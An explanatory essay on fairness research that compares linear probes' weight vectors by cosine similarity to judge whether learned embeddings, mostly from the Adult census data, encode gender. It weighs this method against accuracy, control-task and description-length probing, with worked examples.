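# Comparing linear probes by cosine similarity to find protected attributes in learned embeddings

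## Embeddings, linear probes and the angle between their weight vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information they contain about each input. In fairness research, probes help test whether a model uses a protected attribute it was never given. For example, a lender may train a model on applicants' records without gender, because the law forbids its use or because nobody collected it. Some studies measure the angles between several probes' weight vectors to investigate whether the network encodes gender anyway and, if so, whether its decisions depend on it. This method takes little compute, but it is easy to infer more from an angle than it supports.

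Removing a characteristic from the data does little to stop a model from inferring it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", meaning that other columns let a model work out the missing one. For example, the Adult income data, a US census extract used in much of this research, has a column for each person's household relationship. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes that column's values "husband" and "wife" as near-perfect predictors of sex.

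Removing the obvious columns doesn't solve the problem either. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, dropped gender and marital status from the Adult dataset and trained ordinary classifiers to predict gender from the rest. The best classifier would rank a random man and a random woman in the right order about 94% of the time. They then dropped age, race and every column that correlated with a sensitive one above 0.35. That left education, occupation, type of employment, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours, and the figure was still about 80%.

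Those results concern raw columns. A network computes its embeddings from the columns, so the embeddings can contain at most as much information about gender as the columns do. Training may discard some of that information, and finding out how much remains requires testing the embeddings themselves.

### The probe and its weight vector

An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent one input. The network's encoder turns a person's record into the embedding, and its task head turns the embedding into a prediction. Researchers partly choose where the encoder stops. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) used a three-layer network for the Adult dataset and treated the first layer as the encoder and the other two as the head. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) used three layers for the encoder, the last of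 which outputs 64 numbers, and a single linear layer for the head.

To probe an embedding, a researcher freezes the encoder, which means that its settings no longer change, and collects the embeddings of many people whose gender is on record. The probe then gives each embedding z a score:

score = w·z + b

Here w is the weight vector, with one coefficient for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. The product w·z multiplies each number by its coefficient and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a probe, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and finds the w and b that make the recorded labels most probable. Because the encoder stays frozen, any information the probe uses was already in the embedding.

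In an embedding of two numbers, the fitted probe for "male" might have w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A person at z = (1, 1) then scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88. People at (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) both score 0, a probability of 0.5, so they lie on the decision boundary, the line where the score is 0. The step from (−1, 2) to (1, 0.5) is (2, −1.5), and its dot product with w is 6 − 6 = 0, so the step is at right angles to w.

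Any two points z₁ and z₂ on a linear boundary satisfy w·z + b = 0, and subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(z₁ − z₂) = 0. So w is perpendicular to the boundary and points in the direction in which the score increases fastest. This is why people describe a probe as a direction. Doubling both w and b doubles the length of w and makes the probabilities more extreme, but it doesn't move the boundary.

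Cosine similarity compares two such directions. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose that two more probes on the same embedding have weight vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Between (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Between (4, 3) and (4, −3) it is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, or about 74 degrees.

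Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two weight vectors and leaves out the bias b, so it depends only on the vectors' directions. It does not measure how well either probe classifies people.

### The Adult data and its labels

The Adult dataset is an extract from the March 1994 Current Population Survey. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, and 14 attributes such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours. Many studies use the 45,222 rows that remain after cleaning, as counted in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

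Three kinds of label matter for the probes. The target label is what the model is meant to predict, here whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The protected attribute is a characteristic the decision should not depend on. For Adult, this is usually gender, which the data record only as male or female. A proxy label is a substitute for the protected attribute, made without access to it. For instance, *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation* (Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) trained an encoder without the gender column, sorted the embeddings into two clusters and used each person's cluster as the label. Proxy labels differ from what Cornacchia and colleagues call "proxy features", which are columns such as "relationship" that reveal information about the protected attribute.

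Researchers fit a separate probe to each kind of label, which gives a task probe, an attribute probe and a proxy probe. The task probe is fitted after the model is trained and may not agree with the task head, which produces the model's actual predictions. The proxy labels come from clustering, which numbers the two groups 0 and 1 in an arbitrary order. Swapping these numbers reverses the proxy probe's weight vector and flips the sign of its cosine similarity with each of the other probes.

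The income threshold makes Adult a rather odd test bed. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to the census files and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, and the 89th among women. A standard logistic regression classifies 85% of all people correctly but 92.7% of the women, for whom "below $50,000" is nearly always right. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used Adult, then built replacement datasets from newer surveys.

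The income label is correlated with gender in the cleaned data. Men make up 67.5% of the data, and 24.8% of all people in it earn above the threshold. The rate is 19.8 percentage points higher for men than for women, at roughly 31% and 11%. An encoder that learns to predict income well will therefore tend to learn something about gender, even without a gender column.

### Measures of ranking and of fairness

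Plain accuracy overstates how well a gender probe works on the Adult dataset, because always answering "male" is right for two people in three. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on men and the accuracy on women, so guessing scores 50%. AUROC also corrects for it by measuring the chance that a random member of one class gets a higher score than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 94% reported by Cornacchia and colleagues is an AUROC of 0.94.

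The overlap between income and gender gives a useful baseline for AUROC. If 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, using a perfect yes-or-no income prediction as a score for being male would give an AUROC of about 0.60. A probe that predicts gender from an income model's embedding with an AUROC of 0.60 may therefore have found little beyond income itself.

Two fairness measures describe the model's predictions instead of its embeddings. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, here predictions of an income above $50,000. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires that the prediction be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

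A perfect income predictor on Adult would satisfy equalized odds, because it makes no errors in either group, but it would still have a demographic parity gap of about 20 points. Hardt and colleagues took this as an argument against demographic parity, which rules out the perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ. Others reply that labels can reflect past discrimination, in which case predicting them perfectly does not make a predictor fair. Shkabrii and colleagues agree, and their method mainly targets demographic parity.

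Papers compute these measures differently, so comparing published values takes some care. Du and colleagues report parity as a ratio of the two groups' rates, where 1 is the ideal. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, call the same ratio disparate impact and note that 0.8 has served as a legal threshold for it. The 20-point gap in Adult's true labels corresponds to a ratio of about 0.37. For equalized odds, Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute differences in the two error measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues average them. Du and colleagues add the signed differences, so a gap in favour of men can cancel one in favour of women.

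### Three separate questions

Studies that compare probes tend to run three questions together.

An embedding can be tested for gender information without considering the network's task, or even if the network has no task. The result can depend on the kind of classifier used. When Shkabrii and colleagues froze an ordinary income model for the Adult dataset, a logistic regression recovered gender from the embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 71.7%. A small neural network reached 79.1% on the same embeddings, so they held some gender information that a linear boundary could not capture.

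Anyone who knows the true gender of a modest sample of people could find out whether the proxy matches the attribute by counting how often the proxy labels agree with the true ones, without looking inside the network. An embedding may contain a lot of information about gender even though its clusters follow something else, such as age or type of job.

The task head affects whether the task prediction depends on the attribute, because it may put a lot of weight on the part of the embedding that varies with gender, or none. Even a parity gap is only partial evidence of this dependence. It shows that men and women receive different predictions, which can happen because the model has inferred gender or because the groups differ in hours and occupation.

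Shkabrii and colleagues also trained a model on the Adult dataset with Fair Mixup, a method that adds a fairness penalty during training. Its predictions were nearly even between the groups, with a parity gap of 1.1 points compared with 19.4 in the ordinary model. But gender was easier to find in its embedding, where the linear probe's balanced accuracy was 75.9%, up from 71.7%. Anyone who judged fairness by the probe would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

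Researchers disagree about what to measure. Chaudhari and colleagues compare probes by angle. They fitted all three probes to Adult embeddings and took a high cosine between the proxy and attribute probes as a sign that the embedding holds the attribute, and a low cosine between the proxy and task probes as a sign that the clusters do not follow the task. Others measure prediction, because they hold that an embedding contains gender to the extent that a probe can recover it for people outside the probe's training data. A third approach keeps the angle but weights it by the data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) does this for probes of truthfulness with a "Mahalanobis" cosine, which gives little weight to directions along which the embeddings barely vary.

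## The case for reading an embedding from the angle between probes

Suppose an engineer freezes a network's encoder and retrains only the task head to make it rely less on gender. The embeddings don't change, so a gender probe is as accurate after the retraining as before, and the engineer can't use its accuracy to judge whether the retraining worked. That depends on how the head weights the embedding, and an angle between weight vectors is one way to measure this.

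For a linear head, the connection is exact. Let w_T be the head's weight vector and w_A the weight vector of the gender probe. Take one person's embedding and move it a distance d in the direction of w_A, the direction in which the "male" score rises fastest. The income score then changes by

d × |w_T| × cos(w_T, w_A)

For example, let the gender probe's weights w_A be (3, 4). If the income head's weights are (4, 3), they have length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.96 with w_A, so a step of length 1 along w_A raises the income score by 5 × 0.96 = 4.8. If the head's weights are (4, −3), the same step doesn't change the income score, even though the embedding contains the same information about gender in both cases.

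Two linear classifiers separated by a small angle give similar weights to the same features, so whatever raises one score tends to raise the other. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), a medical imaging study from Denmark, applies this argument to shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data for the wrong reason. A network can use a feature as a shortcut only if its embedding contains that feature, but finding the feature there doesn't prove that the network uses it.

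### Retraining the head on a frozen encoder

Du and colleagues ran almost the same experiment as the engineer. The encoder in their Adult network turned 98 numbers per person into a 50-dimensional embedding. When they plotted 500 people's embeddings in two dimensions, most of the men lay on one side and most of the women on the other. They compared this with a plot of the income labels and judged that the network's head could use gender to predict income.

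Their remedy, representation neutralization, retrains the head on averaged embeddings. For each person, the method picks someone with the same income label and the other gender, and averages their two embeddings. It then trains the head to output the average of the probabilities that the original network gave the pair, after softening them so that none is too close to 0 or 1. Each averaged embedding lies halfway between a man's and a woman's, so relying on gender does little to help the head match its targets. A further penalty discourages the prediction from changing as the mix shifts from an even average towards one of the two people. Strengthening this penalty makes the predictions fairer but less accurate.

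The head has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so it has no single weight vector to compare with a probe's. Du and colleagues got around this as follows:

1. They fitted a linear classifier that predicts gender from the frozen embeddings.
2. They fitted another linear classifier to imitate the head, so that it reproduces the head's decisions instead of the recorded incomes.
3. They took the "Male" weight vector from the gender classifier and the "Positive" (high-income) vector from the imitation.
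4. They computed the cosine between the two.

The cosine fell from 0.272 for the ordinary network to 0.075 after neutralization, so the angle widened from about 74 degrees to about 86. By the formula above, a step in the "Male" direction now moves the imitation's score only about 28% as far as before, relative to the length of its weight vector.

Because the encoder is frozen, this change is in the head, not the embedding. Du and colleagues also interpret the result this way, saying that neutralization adjusts the decision boundary and shifts the head towards task-relevant information. I think this is the cleanest use of the method, because only one of the two vectors can move for any reason other than refitting.

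However, the measurement is only as good as the linear classifier's imitation of the head, and Du and colleagues don't report how often the two agree. A nonlinear head could, for instance, use gender for managers and ignore it for everyone else, and a single weight vector would not distinguish the two cases.

### When the embedding changes too

Pandey, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models*, applied the comparison to a method that alters the embedding. During training, an added layer computes the average and spread of each feature separately for the men and women in a batch, mixes the two sets of statistics in random proportions, and rescales everyone's features to match the mixture. Both groups then have the same average and spread on each feature, so later layers can't use those differences to tell them apart.

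Pandey and colleagues fitted one linear classifier for gender and one for income to the resulting representation of the Adult data. The cosine between the two was 0.06, compared with 0.205 for a plain network. They took the lower value as a sign that the classifier relies more on task information and less on gender.

Here both vectors can change, so the fall in cosine similarity is harder to interpret. The new embedding may contain less information about gender, or it may contain just as much in a direction further from income. The gender classifier's accuracy would help distinguish these two cases, but the paper gives only the cosines and a plot in which men and women look more evenly mixed.

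The paper also lists cosines of 0.075 to 0.2 for Du and colleagues' method, depending on how heavily it weights fairness. If both classifiers predict recorded labels from the output of a frozen encoder, the cosine should not change, because retraining the head changes neither the embeddings nor the labels. The cosine could vary if the representation came from a layer inside the retrained head, or if the income classifier was trained to imitate the head. Pandey and colleagues don't specify which setup they used.

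### Objects and their contexts

Image researchers had already compared weight vectors in a similar way. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues studied networks that recognise an object partly by its usual surroundings in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020). In their training photographs, skis appear with a person about 2,200 times and without one only 29 times. The researchers measured recognition by average precision, which is 100% when a network ranks every photograph containing the object above every photograph without it. An ordinary network scored 91.5% for skis with a person and 2.8% for skis without one.

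One remedy penalises overlap between the image regions that the network uses for the object and those it uses for the context. A second splits the final layer's features into two halves and trains only one half on photographs where the object appears without its context. Splitting the features raised the score for skis alone to 27.0% and barely changed the score for skis with a person.

An appendix reports an average cosine of 0.21 for the ordinary network, 0.19 with the overlap penalty and 0.17 with split features. According to the table's caption, these compare the weight vectors of each object and its context, and the lower values indicate that recognising the object depends less on the context. Du and colleagues reason the same way about income and gender. But the accompanying text describes the cosines as comparing the weights on one half of the features with those on the other half.

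Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the study from scratch, following the description in the text. For each object, they computed the cosine between the two halves of its weight vector. For the ordinary network and the overlap penalty, which define no halves, they split the features at random. The three methods ranked in the same order as in the original study, but the cosines were much smaller: 0.08 for the ordinary network, 0.07 with the overlap penalty and 0.04 with split features. On a fashion dataset, splitting the features lowered the cosine from 0.12 to 0.05. On an animal dataset, it was 0.02 with or without splitting.

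Kim and colleagues thought the low value for split features made sense, since that method is meant to make the halves carry different information. They could not explain why the overlap penalty would lower the cosine, because nothing in it pushes the halves apart.

A more basic problem with comparing halves is that a network's features have no natural order, so the calculation pairs each feature in one half with an arbitrary feature in the other. Shuffling the features within one half would change the cosine but not the predictions. The vectors for an object and its context don't have this problem, because both assign weights to the same features in the same order. The reproduction therefore confirms a pattern of low cosines, but it doesn't test the comparison that the argument about dependence relies on.

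### A shortcut planted on purpose

The best evidence for using the angle comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew where it was. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* used ultrasound images of fetuses. The main task was to classify each image as a standard view of the head, abdomen, femur or thorax. The unwanted information was the model of scanner that produced the image.

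The researchers first trained a network to predict only the view, then froze its encoder and fitted a new classifier for the scanner. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914, so the embedding held plenty of information about the scanner. The researchers projected the classifiers' weight vectors onto the main directions in which the embeddings vary and computed the cosines between the view vectors and the scanner vectors, which were consistently low. They then trained a second network to predict both the view and the scanner. This raised the scanner AUROC to 0.997, but the cosines stayed low.

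Next they built two smaller datasets. One had 300 images for every combination of view and scanner. In the other, about 70% of the images of each view came from a single scanner, so recognising the scanner would help a network guess the view. Performance on both tasks stayed much the same across the datasets, but the cosines rose in the skewed one, especially for the network trained on both tasks. The angle responded to a change in the data that accuracy did not reveal, as supporters of the method would hope.

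The rise has two possible explanations, though. In the skewed data, the scanner and the view predict each other. A scanner classifier can therefore learn to use anatomy, which would bring the vectors closer together even if the view classifier didn't use the scanner. The researchers acknowledge that the cosine doesn't show the direction of the dependence, yet they still call a high value a "reliable indicator of shortcut learning". The same ambiguity affects the Adult data, where a gender probe can gain accuracy by using signs of income.

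The study also shows that a high cosine can mislead when a probe is weak. The researchers applied the method to an existing network that predicts premature birth from images of the cervix. The cosine with cervical length, which doctors use to assess the risk, was moderate, and the cosine with the scanner was weak. Birth weight had a strong cosine, which looks medically sensible because premature babies tend to be small. But the birth-weight classifier had an AUROC of only 0.612, so its weight vector was a poor guide to where the embedding stores birth weight, and the researchers dismissed the high cosine as "functionally meaningless".

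### From the task head to the proxy

Chaudhari and colleagues took the comparison from Du and colleagues but used it to make proxy labels for gender, so that developers without access to the real attribute could still use debiasing methods that require it.

Du and colleagues had also made proxy labels, using the confidence of a deliberately biased income model. Their method labels high-income people as privileged if the model's predictions for them are very confident, and as unprivileged otherwise. For low-income people it does the reverse. Chaudhari and colleagues objected that this relies on a strong assumption about how a biased model treats each group. They wanted labels that came from the other columns and did not simply follow income.

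The embeddings came from two kinds of network, both trained without the gender column. An autoencoder compresses each record into a shorter list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the record from it. A transformer learns to fill in a randomly hidden 15% of the fields from the others. Neither task requires gender, but a network that captures how the columns relate to one another may also capture gender.

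A further loss was meant to keep income out of the embedding. Extra layers turn the embedding into a predicted probability distribution, and the loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far that prediction is from a target distribution. The paper doesn't define the target. If it is the recorded income label, reducing the loss would tend to bring income information into the embedding. Keeping that information out would require something else, such as a target that gives both income labels equal probability. The paper is also unclear about whether the loss trains the whole network or only the extra layers.

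Chaudhari and colleagues then sorted the embeddings into two clusters using k-means, hierarchical clustering or BIRCH. With two kinds of embedding and three algorithms, this gave six sets of proxy labels. They used each set with Fair Mixup and with adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to predict income while making it hard for a second model to guess the protected attribute. They measured fairness using true gender. Without debiasing, the demographic parity gap was 0.20 and the equalized odds gap was 0.11.

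| Labels used for debiasing | Fair Mixup: parity gap | Fair Mixup: equalized odds gap | Adversarial: parity gap | Adversarial: equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gender | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Autoencoder, k-means | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Autoencoder, hierarchical | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, BIRCH | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Transformer, k-means | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
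| Transformer, hierarchical | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Transformer, BIRCH | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Every proxy reduced both gaps and lowered average precision by one to five points. With adversarial debiasing, all six gave a smaller parity gap than true gender did, but this was a weak baseline because true gender only reduced the gap from 0.20 to 0.19. With Fair Mixup, true gender gave a smaller equalized odds gap than any proxy.

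Good debiasing results don't establish that a proxy matches gender. Du and colleagues tested their own method with random labels in place of the proxy labels, on a medical dataset with race as the protected attribute. The equalized odds measure, for which 0 is ideal, still improved from −0.210 to −0.163. With the real proxy labels, it reached −0.099. Random pairs often contain people from different groups, so even random labels reduce bias somewhat.

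Chaudhari and colleagues therefore examined the embeddings directly by comparing their three probes. The cosine between the proxy and attribute probes was 0.25, which they considered high enough to show substantial information about gender. The cosine between the proxy and task probes was 0.02, so they concluded that the clusters do not follow income.

Du and colleagues asked whether a particular head relied on gender, so one of their vectors described the model they were examining, and they wanted a low cosine. Chaudhari and colleagues had no such head and asked a very different question. They fitted the task probe to recorded incomes and wanted a high cosine between the proxy and the attribute as evidence about what the embedding contained.

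The clustering algorithm isn't given people's gender, and it tends to divide them along directions in which their embeddings vary a lot. If the resulting division resembles the one between men and women, gender is probably a prominent part of the embedding. Probe accuracy wouldn't show this, since a probe can also detect gender from a direction in which the embeddings vary little. If the two divisions don't resemble each other, gender may still be prominent, because the clusters may follow something else.

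It is harder to say whether a cosine similarity of 0.25 is high enough to support the argument. It corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, and only about 6% of the attribute vector's squared length lies along the proxy vector. The similarity expected by chance depends on how many dimensions the embedding has.

### What the two cosines leave open

The paper omits results that would help readers judge these figures. It doesn't give the accuracy of any of the three probes, so readers can't rule out the problem that the ultrasound researchers found with birth weight. It also doesn't report how often the proxy labels agree with true gender, although Chaudhari and colleagues had both labels for everyone in the dataset.

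The paper also does not say which embedding it used to compute the cosines. The embedding could come from the autoencoder or the transformer, with any of the three clustering algorithms, and the paper does not give its number of dimensions. The choice could matter, since the parity gap under adversarial debiasing ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 across the six proxies. Each cosine is a single value, with no repeated runs to show how much it varies.

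The last omission is the cosine between the attribute and task probes, the closest equivalent to what Du and colleagues measured. The other two cosines don't determine it. Even if the proxy probe is similar to the gender probe and orthogonal to the income probe, the gender and income probes may not be close to orthogonal.

Let a, p and t be the attribute, proxy and task vectors, each scaled to length 1. Split a and t into a part along p and a part at right angles to p. The parts along p have lengths 0.25 and 0.02, and they contribute 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 to the cosine between a and t. The remaining parts have lengths √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.968 and √(1 − 0.02²) ≈ 0.9998. Nothing fixes the angle between them, so they can contribute anything from −0.968 to 0.968. This gives

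−0.96 ≤ cos(a, t) ≤ 0.97

A three-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let p = (1, 0, 0) and let the attribute vector be a = (0.25, 0.968, 0). If the task vector is t = (0.02, 0.9998, 0), then a and t are 13 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.97. If t = (0.02, 0, 0.9998), their cosine is 0.005. If t = (0.02, −0.9998, 0), it is −0.96. All three cases match the published cosines of 0.25 between p and a and 0.02 between p and t. The arbitrary numbering of the clusters does not change this range.

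The embedding could therefore store gender and income in nearly the same direction, in unrelated directions or in nearly opposite ones. A proxy probe much closer to the attribute probe would narrow the range. If their cosine had been 0.95 instead of 0.25, the cosine between the attribute and task probes would have to lie between about −0.29 and 0.33.

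## The case for measuring information by how well a probe predicts

Chaudhari and colleagues compared three probes to judge how much information about gender an embedding contains. Many researchers would use only the gender probe and measure this by how well it predicts gender for new people. On this view, the direction of the weight vector doesn't matter.

### Leakage

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) supplied the terms for this view. A protected attribute has "leaked" into an embedding if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the embedding with better than chance accuracy, and is "guarded" if nobody can.

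Their networks learned to predict either a tweet's sentiment, which the researchers took from its emojis, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The researchers then froze each network and trained an "attacker", a small neural network, to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the embeddings. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The attackers identified race with 64.5% accuracy from the sentiment network and 71.5% from the mention network. Accuracy for gender and age was about 60%.

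In another test, they skewed the training tweets so that race and sentiment were correlated, and the attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, because otherwise it could have scored well just by recognising sentiment. The same precaution makes sense for the Adult data, where income is a clue to gender.

Showing that an attribute is guarded is difficult because no experiment can try every classifier. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with adversarial training, the network predicting race during training ended up at 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. A new classifier with the same architecture then reached 56.0% on the same tweets.

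An attacker's success can also mislead. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments without adversarial training. The attackers scored 56.8% for gender and 67.9% for age on tweets from the same collection by authors they had not seen. On other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, they scored between 50% and 52%, because they had learned patterns peculiar to the first collection.

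Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that how well a probe can decode an attribute depends on the evaluation data as well as the model. A probe that predicts gender for a random held-out part of the Adult dataset works for Americans surveyed in 1994, but a bank would need to test it again on its own applicants.

### Accuracy needs a baseline

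Balanced accuracy and AUROC correct for the surplus of men in the Adult data, but they don't correct for what income reveals. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for the highest AUROC anyone could reach by predicting the attribute from the task label alone:

1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the two groups' rates of the positive label. For Adult, β is 0.198, which gives the baseline of about 0.60 mentioned earlier. A gender probe that scores clearly above this must have found something besides income. A probe that scores below it may have done so as well, because it may not have made full use of income.

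Another worry is that a probe may predict well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the embeddings encode the attribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using embeddings from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

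A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have reached much of its score by memorising words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the control task as a baseline, because the best possible model for it is a pure memoriser and the task doesn't much resemble natural language.

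The control also relies on words recurring, so that a label memorised in training helps with new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, describes control tasks more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. Giving each row a random label would be little use for Adult, because nearly every row is a different person. Memorising one person's label doesn't help with the next, so any probe would score about 50% on held-out people.

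A better control for fairness research would keep the link between gender and income and break gender's links to everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict an outcome from the model's internal state at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and the outcome is more common at early positions. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so only position helps predict them. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by 0.28 on average for one model and 0.26 for another. For Adult, a similar control would shuffle gender among people with the same income label and retrain the probe. The shuffled probe could use only income, so its AUROC should be at most about 0.60, and any excess in the real probe's score would come from other information.

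### Measuring information in bits

Description-length probing corrects for memorisation differently, by measuring how much effort it takes to learn the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) presents this as a message between two people. Alice knows everyone's embedding and label, Bob knows only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the embeddings predict the labels well, she can send a short message. But Bob also needs the probe, so the message must include the bits needed to describe it.

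The "online" version avoids sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block of people without any compression.
2. Both train the same probe on that block.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block of labels.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ people, the total length is

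L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | embedding)

The sum runs over everyone after the first block, and p is the probability that the latest probe gave to the person's true label. A pattern shortens most of the message if the probe can learn it from a few people, but very little if the probe has to memorise it.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a larger neural network as the probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy was a misleading measure of what the embeddings encode. The code length was correctly shorter for the real labels, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. The gap was wider on the next layer, with 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones.

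The method would also give the Adult data a clear baseline. Sending 45,222 people's genders at one bit each takes 45,222 bits, but a code that takes into account that 67.5% are men needs only about 41,100. If a probe gets the total below that, the embeddings contain information about gender. The expected saving can't exceed the mutual information, which is all the information the embeddings contain about gender.

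Li and Abd-Almageed (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, also prefer mutual information. They argue that a small network can find a correlation between a protected attribute and many numbers that have nothing to do with it. This is a strong objection to measuring accuracy on the training data, but a probe that has fitted noise will fail when tested on new people. Their measure divides the mutual information by the attribute's entropy, the number of bits needed to send it without the embedding, to give a score from 0 to 1. They estimate the mutual information by training a neural network, so their measure still depends on how well a network fits the data.

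### Two cases where the cosine misleads

Two examples show that the cosine between the proxy and gender probes, whether high or low, does not measure how much gender information an embedding contains.

Suppose an embedding has 50 uncorrelated numbers, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1 within each gender. Men average 0.1 higher than women on the first number, and the other 49 have the same distribution for both. The two proxy groups also differ by 0.1 on the first number and on nothing else. With enough data, both probes put all their weight on the first number, so their cosine is 1.

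The gender probe is almost useless, though. The difference between a random man's score and a random woman's has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the man scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 0.53

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal numbers of men and women, even the best possible code would save only about 0.002 bits per person.

Now suppose the first number is positive for every man and negative for every woman. The second number is independent of the first, is positive half the time, and determines the proxy label. The gender probe then points along the first axis and the proxy probe along the second. Their cosine is 0, but the embedding still reveals everyone's gender.

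How well a probe predicts depends on how far apart the groups lie along its direction, relative to the spread within them. Cosine similarity ignores this. The cosine of 0.25 that Chaudhari and colleagues reported is compatible with a gender probe that barely beats guessing and with one that is always right.

These examples also weaken the argument that a high cosine shows that gender is prominent in the embedding. If the first number in the first example varied much more than the others, k-means would tend to split people along it. The proxy and gender probes would then point the same way, even if men and women hardly differed.

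### What the cosine says about the proxy

The cosine is better suited to testing whether the proxy resembles gender. But fitting the gender probe requires people's true genders, and anyone who has them can count how often the proxy is right.

For the count, a researcher should try both numberings of the clusters, keep the better one, and use balanced accuracy so that a proxy that labels everyone male scores only 50%.

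Agreement and cosine can differ widely. In the first example, suppose the clustering splits people at the midpoint between the two averages on the first number. The cosine is still 1, but the proxy matches gender for only 52% of people. Flipping 30% of the true gender labels at random would shrink the gender gap but keep its direction, so the cosine would stay at 1 while agreement fell to 70%.

Errors like these matter to anyone who uses a proxy for debiasing. Shkabrii and colleagues tested their method, FairSplit, with bad gender labels on a dataset of celebrity faces. With correct labels, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 52.8 points to 18.3. With 30% of the labels missing, the gap still fell to 28.0, but with 30% wrong, the improvement disappeared. A developer who checked only the cosine could easily miss this problem.

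Alongside the count, the cosine is still a reasonable way to diagnose a proxy's errors, provided both probes predict well enough for their directions to mean anything. If a proxy is right for 70% of people, a cosine near 1 suggests that its errors are random, whereas a low cosine suggests that the proxy follows something else, such as occupation.

### How many directions carry gender

Comparing two weight vectors makes it tempting to treat the gender probe's vector as *the* gender direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, showed that many other directions also predict gender. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for gender with weight vector w and removes that direction from every embedding z:

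z − (z·w / |w|²) w

The classifier now gives everyone the same score. The method then trains a new classifier on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no classifier does better than guessing. Each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

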